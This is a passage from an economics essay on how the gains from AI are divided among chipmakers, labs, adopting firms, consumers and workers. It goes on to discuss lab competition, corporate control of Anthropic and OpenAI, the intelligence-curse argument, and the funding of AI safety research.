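| Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) | Law students on complex legal assignments | 50 to 130% faster, with better documents |
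| Merali (2024) | 300 professional translators | 12% less time for each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model |
| METR (2025) | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well | 19% more time |

The least skilled workers usually gained the most. The bottom fifth of the customer-support staff solved 36 percent more problems per hour, and the weaker translators gained about four times as much as the stronger ones.

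The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed they had seen a 20 percent cut. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2023 that consultants who used GPT-4 did better on tasks within its ability but worse on tasks just beyond it, because they trusted wrong answers that looked plausible.

Newer models seem to speed up developers, whereas the tools in METR's first trial slowed them down. When METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Merali's result also suggests that better models help more. If each tenfold increase in training compute cuts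 a translator's time by 12 percent, a hundredfold increase would cut it by about 23 percent.

AI can save a lot of time on some tasks while benefiting a firm only a little. If AI cuts the time for some tasks by 40 percent, and those tasks fill a fifth of an employee's week, it frees 8 percent of the week. The firm gains less if the employee spends part of that time checking the AI's work. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey on ChatGPT use to Danish official records for 11 occupations and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

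The economist Daron Acemoglu used experimental results to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. The gain in efficiency is roughly the share of national output that comes from tasks AI can do profitably, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. He estimated the share at about 4.6 percent and the saving at about 14 percent, which gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years. Both estimates are based on what early chatbots could do. If AI could profitably do tasks that make up 20 percent of output and save 30 percent on each, the same calculation would give 6 percent.

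### What firms report

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, uses Census Bureau data to estimate that about 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. Gowder, summarising the note, reports that more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69 percent of firms were using AI.

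The two results are compatible because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 9 small firms and 9 large ones use AI, 18 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 83 percent of workers.

A firm counted as an AI adopter may use it very little. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives that also found wide but shallow use. The executives reported positive effects on productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. METR's developers also overestimated AI's effect on their speed, so surveys that ask people how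 much AI has helped them probably exaggerate the benefit.

Even so, more than 80 percent of executives in the four-country survey said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

The consulting firm PwC claims that a fifth of companies receive 74 percent of the value from AI. If so, the average company in that fifth gets about eleven times as much as the average company outside it. PwC sells advice to companies that fear falling behind, so it has a reason to stress the gap. The claim would also mean less if the leading fifth were much larger than the rest, since large companies earn most of the profit from almost anything.

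Independent economists expect the gains to be uneven. In July 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that firms fall into three groups. Most have not yet used AI at any significant scale. Some have become less productive for now, because they hired people to experiment with AI and have gained little from it so far. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and have gained a great deal.

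Some of the leaders' gains may come from their rivals. Baslandze and colleagues found that adopters benefited mainly through new products and higher demand, not lower costs. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose relative to other firms' after they adopted AI. Suppose two translation agencies have 100 clients each, and ten clients move to the one that has adopted AI. The adopter is now 20 clients ahead, but the two agencies together have no more clients than before.

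Banque de France's survey report *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* finds that more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, slightly fewer jobs, and no significant fall in their own prices, so they expect to keep most of the gain. Each firm may be assuming that it will stay ahead of its competitors, but they cannot all do so. In the translation example, clients began to receive the gain only when a second agency caught up.

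### Growth from building and growth from using

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Furman calculates that this matches the average since the end of 2019. Growth was slower before the pandemic, but if AI had recently transformed American firms, growth in the latest year should have been above that average.

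The early 2026 figures looked better. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought a "harvest phase" had started after productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. In March, Imas also saw the first signs of AI in the national figures (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, think the pickup began before generative AI had spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told Yicai that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from firms getting more out of the same staff and equipment, and that growth from this source had since turned negative.

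Building data centres adds to growth even if nobody uses them well. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. About 1 percentage point of that went to imports, which do not count towards American output. After allowing for other effects, such as higher interest rates, Furman estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices also led households to spend more, which brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

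Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large." In July, Furman roughly guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Using AI may therefore have added about as much to output as building it has.

The two gains differ in how long they last. A firm that learns to do its work in fewer hours keeps that ability. But if construction stopped and the rise in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The boom also has drawbacks for other industries. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

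These estimates come from one model, and Furman left out any productivity gain from the new equipment. But the import figure shows that a country can lead the world in AI while much of what it spends on the buildout goes to foreign factories.

### What consumers gain

The Stanford survey of American users put their gains from free or cheap chatbots at $183 billion a year in July 2026, and national statistics miss most of this. The total is roughly 0.5 percent of American GDP, which Furman's figures imply is about $34 trillion. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that is equivalent to about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

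This is too small to hide a productivity boom, at least for now. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that sceptics in the 1990s underrated online shopping and fast home internet, from which economists have since estimated large gains to households. The estimates for AI could also rise as people find new uses for it.

Customers of firms that use AI should gain too, but statistics can capture this gain. If translation agencies cut their price from $100 to $30 a document, and statisticians track that price, they will record higher output per hour in the industry. They will miss the gain only if they use the wrong price index, or if agencies charge the same price for a better translation.

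Some consumers have lost money so far, because AI companies' demand for memory chips has made phones and computers more expensive. Carollo and colleagues think these price increases have raised overall inflation.

### Pay and young workers

International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of American domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. Hourly pay therefore grew at an annual rate of only about 2.9 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the August Jobs Report*, notes that average hourly wage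 growth had slowed to 3.1 percent a year, from more than 4 percent in most of 2023 and 2024.

A boom in chip sales can lower labour's share of income even if no employer has used AI to replace workers, and suppliers' profits could explain much of the latest fall. Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter is equivalent to about 0.9 percent of American domestic income. Without that profit, and with everything else unchanged, labour's share would be about 50.1 percent. This overstates Nvidia's effect, because some of its profit may not count as American income. Labour's share had also been falling since about 2000, long before generative AI.

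There is better evidence of harm to young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 percent relative to the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing.

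The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them rather than as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in the education that jobs require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or allow for interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

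*You’re (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in government records. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. But hiring fell immediately, before many firms could have reorganised around AI. This suggests that something else, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, also played a part.

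*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found the same decline in hiring in France but no clear fall in employment. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. But the number of young people leaving permanent jobs in the most exposed occupations also fell, by 23 percent. A group of firms that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77. The number employed would hardly change, but someone looking for a first job would find far fewer openings.

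*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll results, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job less exposed to AI. The loss would then appear in later earnings. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are struggling to get jobs exposed to AI while employment of older workers rises, but it attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

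In the experiments, beginners gained most from AI, yet firms seem to be hiring fewer of them. Suppose a support centre has ten new employees who each solve 100 problems a week. If AI helps each one solve 136, the centre needs only seven or eight of them, unless customers bring it more problems. The saving goes to the centre or its customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay in exposed jobs had barely responded, so the young people who were hired do not seem to have gained much either.

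Merali's translators earned 16 percent more per minute for each tenfold increase in model compute, mostly because they finished each paid task sooner. In an ordinary market, agencies could respond by paying less per document. Translation is also among the occupations most exposed to AI in the French study.

### Delay, a small effect or uncounted gains

Three explanations could account for large gains in experiments and small ones in national figures. Firms may be in the early part of a J-curve, paying to reorganise before the benefits arrive. AI's effect on the whole economy may be small. Or the gains may already have gone to customers in forms that statisticians do not count. Researchers could collect data to distinguish between these explanations.

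| | Early J-curve | Small effect | Uncounted gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at early, heavy users | Falls, then rises above rivals' | Stays close to rivals' | Rises only after correcting for price and quality |
| Staff time spent on reorganising | Large and growing fast | Small | Either |
| Price or quality of exposed services | Improves later | Changes little | Has already improved |
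| Value consumers place on AI | Either | Stays modest | Large and rising |

The evidence so far best fits a small effect, mainly because most firms still use AI very little. Their use can grow quickly, so today's figures are a poor guide to the eventual effect. Uncounted gains to consumers are probably worth only a fraction of a percentage point of growth a year. French firms plan to keep their prices unchanged, which also suggests that customers have not yet benefited much.

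A J-curve is possible, but nobody has shown that one is under way. Furman's group of firms that have become less productive is consistent with the start of one. The size of a J-curve would depend on how much firms are spending on reorganisation. Under the correction that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used for computers, uncounted investment worth 1 percent of national output and doubling every year would hide about one percentage point of growth a year. If that investment were a tenth as large, it would hide about a tenth of a point.

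Statistical agencies could ask firms how many hours their staff spend redesigning work around AI. They could also ask how much firms spend on AI instead of whether they use it, and link the answers to each firm's sales, payroll and prices over several years. Labs and cloud companies already know how much AI each customer uses, though they have little reason to publish it. Researchers could pay consumers who agree to give up chatbots for a month, and check that they do, to measure a real choice instead of a hypothetical answer.

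## What the division of gains implies for the power of AI labs

The best-known argument that AI labs will keep little of the value they create rests partly on adopters' slow progress. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who published it in May 2026, think the labs have bet hundreds of billions of dollars that whoever has the most capable model will capture the gains. They expect the gains to go instead to hardware suppliers and the firms that use AI.

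The labs' customers can leave easily. A firm that sends text to a model and gets text back can change supplier by editing a setting. If it has adapted a model to its own data, it keeps both the data and the adapted version. Open-weight models also limit how much the labs can charge. In May, the most widely used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

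Those prices are also evidence against the premise, because many customers were paying 22 times as much when they could have switched. Price per token matters little when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a programming task takes 100,000 tokens, which cost $2.50 on the expensive model and about 12 cents on the cheap one, and a failed attempt wastes $50 of an engineer's time. If the expensive model fails 5 percent of the time and the cheap one 15 percent, the expected cost of the task is $5 with the expensive model and about $7.60 with the cheap one. The lab selling the expensive model could double its price and still keep the customer. If a failure wasted only $1, the cheap model would cost much less overall. The ceiling on the lab's price is therefore much lower for routine work than for work where errors matter.

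The labs' suppliers are in a far stronger position. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers each control something a newcomer could not copy quickly, and in the spring of 2026 even Nvidia's older chips were getting more expensive to rent. This premise is the best supported of the three, at least for the next few years. But Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, points out that hardware bottlenecks are physical and visible, so high prices attract investment in new capacity.

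The last premise is that better models would not help most organisations much, because something else limits them. A tax authority could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on putting hospital records on computers, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one is worth little compared with reorganising the work.

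The surveys of adopters fit this well, but the premise applies to existing organisations. New cotton mills in North Carolina had no old shafts to remove, and most started with electricity. New firms built around AI could likewise avoid much of the reorganising, and they would have more use for a better model.

### How a lab could keep its customers

Switching labs is harder for a firm whose AI agent does part of its work. Suppose an insurer has an agent that reads claims, looks up policies and approves small payments. Staff have spent months deciding what it may do alone and testing it on old claims. Another lab's model may be as good on average but make different mistakes, so the insurer has to test everything again before trusting it with money. This retesting is a switching cost, so the current lab can charge more. That cost may fall, though, because a capable model can do much of the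 testing itself.

Long contracts offer weaker protection. A three-year agreement secures a lab's revenue for that period, but the lab usually gives a discount in return, and the customer can compare prices again when the agreement ends.

A lab can also improve its models if it sees how a firm's staff correct its agents. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will give any lab a lasting lead outside programming, partly because the gap between rivals is smaller than it was in search. Catalini expects companies to keep the records of their own work private and use them to train open-weight models, which could match the best labs' models on the tasks those companies care about.

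A lab can also sell finished work. In the translation example, it could set up its own agency and charge each client according to what the document is worth. Rival agencies using the open-weight model at $30 a document would still limit its price, but the lab would earn any profit from organising the work. If adopters struggle mainly with organisation, a lab that does the organising for them is selling something scarcer than a model.

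The danger is that the lab's customers become its competitors. Catalini tells how the Pennsylvania Railroad, then the world's largest freight carrier, backed an affiliate that moved into oil refining in the 1870s. Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railroad's oil traffic, sent its freight to rival lines. The Pennsylvania cut its rates so far that it sometimes paid shippers more than it charged them. The railroad gave up in 1877 after a strike drained its funds, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Within months the railroad was paying Standard Oil 20 cents a barrel even on oil it carried for Standard's rivals. Standard Oil could win because it had other railroads to use. A software company that builds on one lab's model is in a similar position as long as another lab sells a model about as good.

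A lab might avoid the problem by keeping its best models to itself. Competitors could not study the models' answers, and the lab could use the models to develop products that patents protect, such as medicines. Catalini thinks a small lead is worth most in fields where a patent can turn it into a lasting right to exclude others. But a lab that sells less access gives up revenue it needs to pay for compute.

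The most important reply is that a lead may compound. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If a lab is three months ahead and AI doubles its research pace while its rivals' pace stays the same, then three months later it will be six months ahead, measured by how long the rivals would need to catch up at their usual pace. The gap stops widening once the rivals get the same help. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's conclusion would be most wrong if one lab's lead kept growing in this way.

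### One lab or many

The theses depend on several labs continuing to compete. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than several could. This is because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. If training costs $10 billion and each task costs $1 to run, the average cost per task is $11 for a lab that handles a billion tasks and $2 for one that handles ten billion. Scarce talent, data and computing power also keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

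So far the frontier has also been crowded. A summary of their later work for INET, an economics research institute, describes a fiercely competitive market with at least 14 companies in October 2024. The two findings are compatible because investors have been funding the competition. A lab that would fail on revenue from customers alone can operate for years on its shareholders' money, and its presence holds down other labs' prices. If investors become less willing to fund these labs, some will drop out and the rest will find it easier to raise prices.

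Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also consider the risk that the market tips towards one firm, and warn that with far more capable AI, market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, treats concentration as built into the technology, because firms that already have compute and data will pull ahead as long as progress comes from ever larger models. Moggi agrees with Garicano and Saa-Requejo that control of the infrastructure brings profit, so the two accounts differ mainly over companies that own both infrastructure and models. Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, fits Moggi's account much better than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

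### Power without profit

Even if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right about profits, labs could still be very powerful. Nvidia is far more profitable than Anthropic, yet Anthropic decides who may use its models, for what purposes and with what safeguards. It gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use the compute for research and safety.

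Chipmakers and cloud companies can stop a lab from growing, but they have little say over what its models will and won't do. Nvidia rations its chips, so it has to choose which customers to supply. If it sold to the highest bidder, it would earn more now but have less control over who gets its chips. Cloud companies can withhold capacity, as SpaceX could from Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

Competition limits a lab's power over access much as it limits profit. A company that one lab turns away can buy from another, or use an open-weight model that is about three months behind. Competition weakens safeguards more, because they are only as good as those of the least careful supplier. If nine labs refuse to help with a cyberattack and a tenth agrees, the nine have at most delayed it. Vipra and Korinek note that a dominant lab has more reason to consider safety risks, while competing labs may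 release products sooner and spend less on safety research. They also warn that if the whole economy relied on one or two models, a single flaw could do damage everywhere at once.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect labs to earn low profits, but they still fear that labs or their governments might ration access or use it as a weapon. They propose that middle powers such as the European countries pool their money to build an open-weight model one or two steps behind the best. One reader, who helped write an earlier proposal for a public European AI project, replied that independent tests show open models lagging further behind than their published scores suggest. If so, the shared model would need to be better than today's open models to give those countries a real alternative.

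Raising capital also gives a lab power long before it makes a profit. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, of which Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion under earlier agreements. Anthropic can use that money to hire researchers and reserve computing that rivals then cannot use, though it has already committed much of it to its suppliers. A lab can keep raising capital only while investors expect large profits later. If the low-profit theses proved right and investors came to believe them, this source of power would shrink before the others.

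Political influence costs much less than compute. A tenth of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue would be $68 million, far more than a single company usually spends on lobbying in Washington. Labs also have information about their models that legislators need. Vipra and Korinek list lobbying for favourable rules among the ways a leading lab could keep competitors out. Catalini criticizes Anthropic's campaign for regulation on the same grounds, arguing that strict requirements would favour labs that can afford large legal and safety teams. The objection has merit, but it applies to almost any costly safety rule, and Catalini grants that the safety concerns may be sincere.

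### Who controls a lab

In practice, whoever controls the company has power over its model. Anthropic separated votes from profits when it went public. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
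| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still hold a majority of the vote on general matters. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent and have no vote on those matters. In the 1920s, the promoters of electricity holding companies had to own at least a small share of the capital to control a utility. Anthropic's founders don't need to own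 any, although each must avoid selling so many shares that the others can remove them from the founders' company.

The founders decide by majority how to use their votes. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Their special share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The trust's five trustees choose their own successors and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. In October, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

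The power to elect most of the directors may not give the trust control of the company. In October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust agreement is not public. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trustees look better suited to running a company well than to judging AI risk.

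A foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business and has the right to appoint and remove every OpenAI director. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus does not clearly state who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

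In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI was worth little without the employees who were ready to leave. Staff at any lab have similar leverage as long as the lab depends on their work. If AI came to do most of the research, staff would lose some of that leverage, and formal control would matter more.

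### When governments stepped in

Governments have often restrained the suppliers of important technologies, but they have usually acted late. American states took 25 years to begin regulating electricity prices, and Congress restricted utility holding companies only after their collapse had ruined investors. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, 34 years after the company defeated the Pennsylvania Railroad.

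High profits alone seldom led governments to intervene. Intel and Microsoft charged as much as buyers would pay, but computers kept getting cheaper, so few buyers complained. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998 mainly because it had used Windows to shut out a rival web browser. A judge ordered the company's breakup in 2000, and an appeals court reversed the order a year later. In 1956, the government settled a case against AT&T by making it license its existing patents without charge, which let other firms use the transistor but left AT&T's telephone monopoly in place for almost three more decades. The main issue in both cases was whether other firms could enter the market. A lab could therefore face government action for refusing to serve some customers, even if it earns very little.

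Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the most advanced labs somewhat like utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. Regulators could supervise electricity partly because every kilowatt-hour is the same, but AI models change every few months and their safety is much harder to measure than voltage. Limiting a lab to a fixed percentage return on its investment would also reward it for buying more compute, just as similar rules rewarded electric utilities for building more power plants.

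Governments move much faster when they see a threat to national security. In December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War, the United States took control of its railways and ran them until 1920. Catalini thinks the threat of such action limits the labs' power, because the fields where better AI is worth most are those where states can use procurement, compulsory access or nationalisation. He writes that the labs need to be successful to stay independent, "but not too successful." But state control would give power over AI to whoever runs the government, and they may use it worse.

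### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need their work. Workers pay taxes, staff the army and can strike. A government that depends on them has reason to provide schools, hospitals and some political rights. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, whoever controlled it would no longer have that reason, and might let most people's living standards and rights decline.

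The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency some political scientists see for oil-rich countries to be less democratic and to invest less in their people. A ruler who lives on oil revenue needs the goodwill of oil companies and soldiers more than that of taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior staff and then by automating the levels above. Hiring of young people has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, which is consistent with the first step, but total employment is still growing, and the argument depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone.

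Companies' need for customers with money to spend, which some people raise in reply, would not protect workers for long, since the owners of AI could sell to one another and to governments. A better objection is that oil does not determine how a country is governed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue for its citizens. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can resist the resource curse, and want to strengthen democracy before AI weakens the people who defend it. They also want AI to spread widely, in forms that make people more productive.

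Who keeps the gains from AI affects how much power the labs have, which the analogy with oil can obscure. Oil money comes from a few wells that a government can easily tax or seize. If competition between labs passed most of AI's value on to customers, no small group would have a comparable source of income, and the owners of AI would find it harder to buy political support. But lower prices do not make up for a lost wage. If a translated document costs $90 less than before, a translator who has lost a $50,000 salary would need to buy more than 550 a year to break even.

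Governments today have strong reasons to want people in work. Taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue. If profits replaced wages, the United States could tax the companies instead, and would resemble an oil state, which relies little on taxing its people's wages. Britain might lose the wage taxes without gaining the profits, because British customers buy from OpenAI's Irish or American arm. Britain would do better if labs earned little and British firms kept the gains, since it could tax those firms. But the government would then depend on the firms that had replaced their workers.

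## How the division of gains affects money for AI safety

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Governments can fund this work with some of the tax they collect from AI companies and their customers, and Britain has had an institute for it since 2023. But most of the money comes from labs, which pay for safety research from their revenue or from investors' money, and from people who grew rich from technology companies and donate some of their wealth. Laws can also require precautions, and courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives companies a reason to prevent it.

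Each of these sources depends on who keeps the gains from AI.

| Source | Gains go to chipmakers | Gains go to labs | Gains go to adopters and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab budgets | Depend on investors, and compute stays expensive | Profit can pay, if managers choose | Depend on investors and on what customers demand |
| Gifts | Shares belong mostly to funds with no special interest in AI safety | Very large, but they rise and fall with lab share prices | Spread over millions of people, few of whom would give to it |
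| Taxes | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Mainly the United States | Every country that uses AI |
| Rules and liability | Labs have little to lose in court | Labs can afford precautions and have more to lose | Labs have little to lose, so courts may turn to adopters |

Safety researchers outside the labs are customers too, since they rent chips and pay to use models. If competition passes the gains on to customers, each grant buys more research.

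### What labs spend

Labs disclose little about their safety budgets. The most specific figure, for the week of 13 to 20 July, is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI itself used about 12 percent that week.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If about three quarters of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, and the July week was typical, safety work used roughly $400 million of compute in those three months. The true effort is larger, because this figure leaves out salaries and, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. But each lab decides for itself what counts as safety, and some of that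 work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, also makes the model easier to sell.

AI companies' promises to fund safety are less reliable than measurements of what they do. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received the compute. The LessWrong forum post *how much of ai labs research is safety* found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had been falling, though the company may have begun to publish more about its products.

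A lab that depends on investors' money has to cut spending when they lose patience, and safety research is an easy target because customers don't see it. Profit removes that pressure but does not oblige a lab to spend more on safety. Anthropic's prospectus says the company must balance its shareholders' income against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, but does not say how much weight each gets. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company wide leeway to judge its own success. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

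### Gifts from technology fortunes

Until recently, most private money for AI safety came from earlier technology booms. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $34 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI.

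Shares in AI labs could provide far more money for safety. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

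The foundation has spent little of this so far. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.02 percent of its assets. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law that requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion in its case. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical ways to limit AI's risks, but it did not say how the money would be divided between them.

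Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei owned 240.6 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Eighty percent of that is 192.5 million shares, worth $16 billion at the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November. If the company's value halved, they would be worth $8 billion.

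A charity that receives the gift may suffer more than this suggests. Suppose it promises researchers $800 million a year based on the $16 billion. Without investment returns, the money would have lasted twenty years, but after the fall it lasts ten.

The same fall would halve the value of everything else that Anthropic and its staff have set aside. The table uses share counts from Lichtenberg and from Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

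| Pledge | Shares (billion) | Value at $83 ($ billion) | Value at $41.50 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 1.35 | 112 | 56 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 | 70 | 35 |
| Employees' gifts and the company's matching gifts | about 0.80 | 66 | 33 |
| Total | about 3.0 | 249 | 124 |

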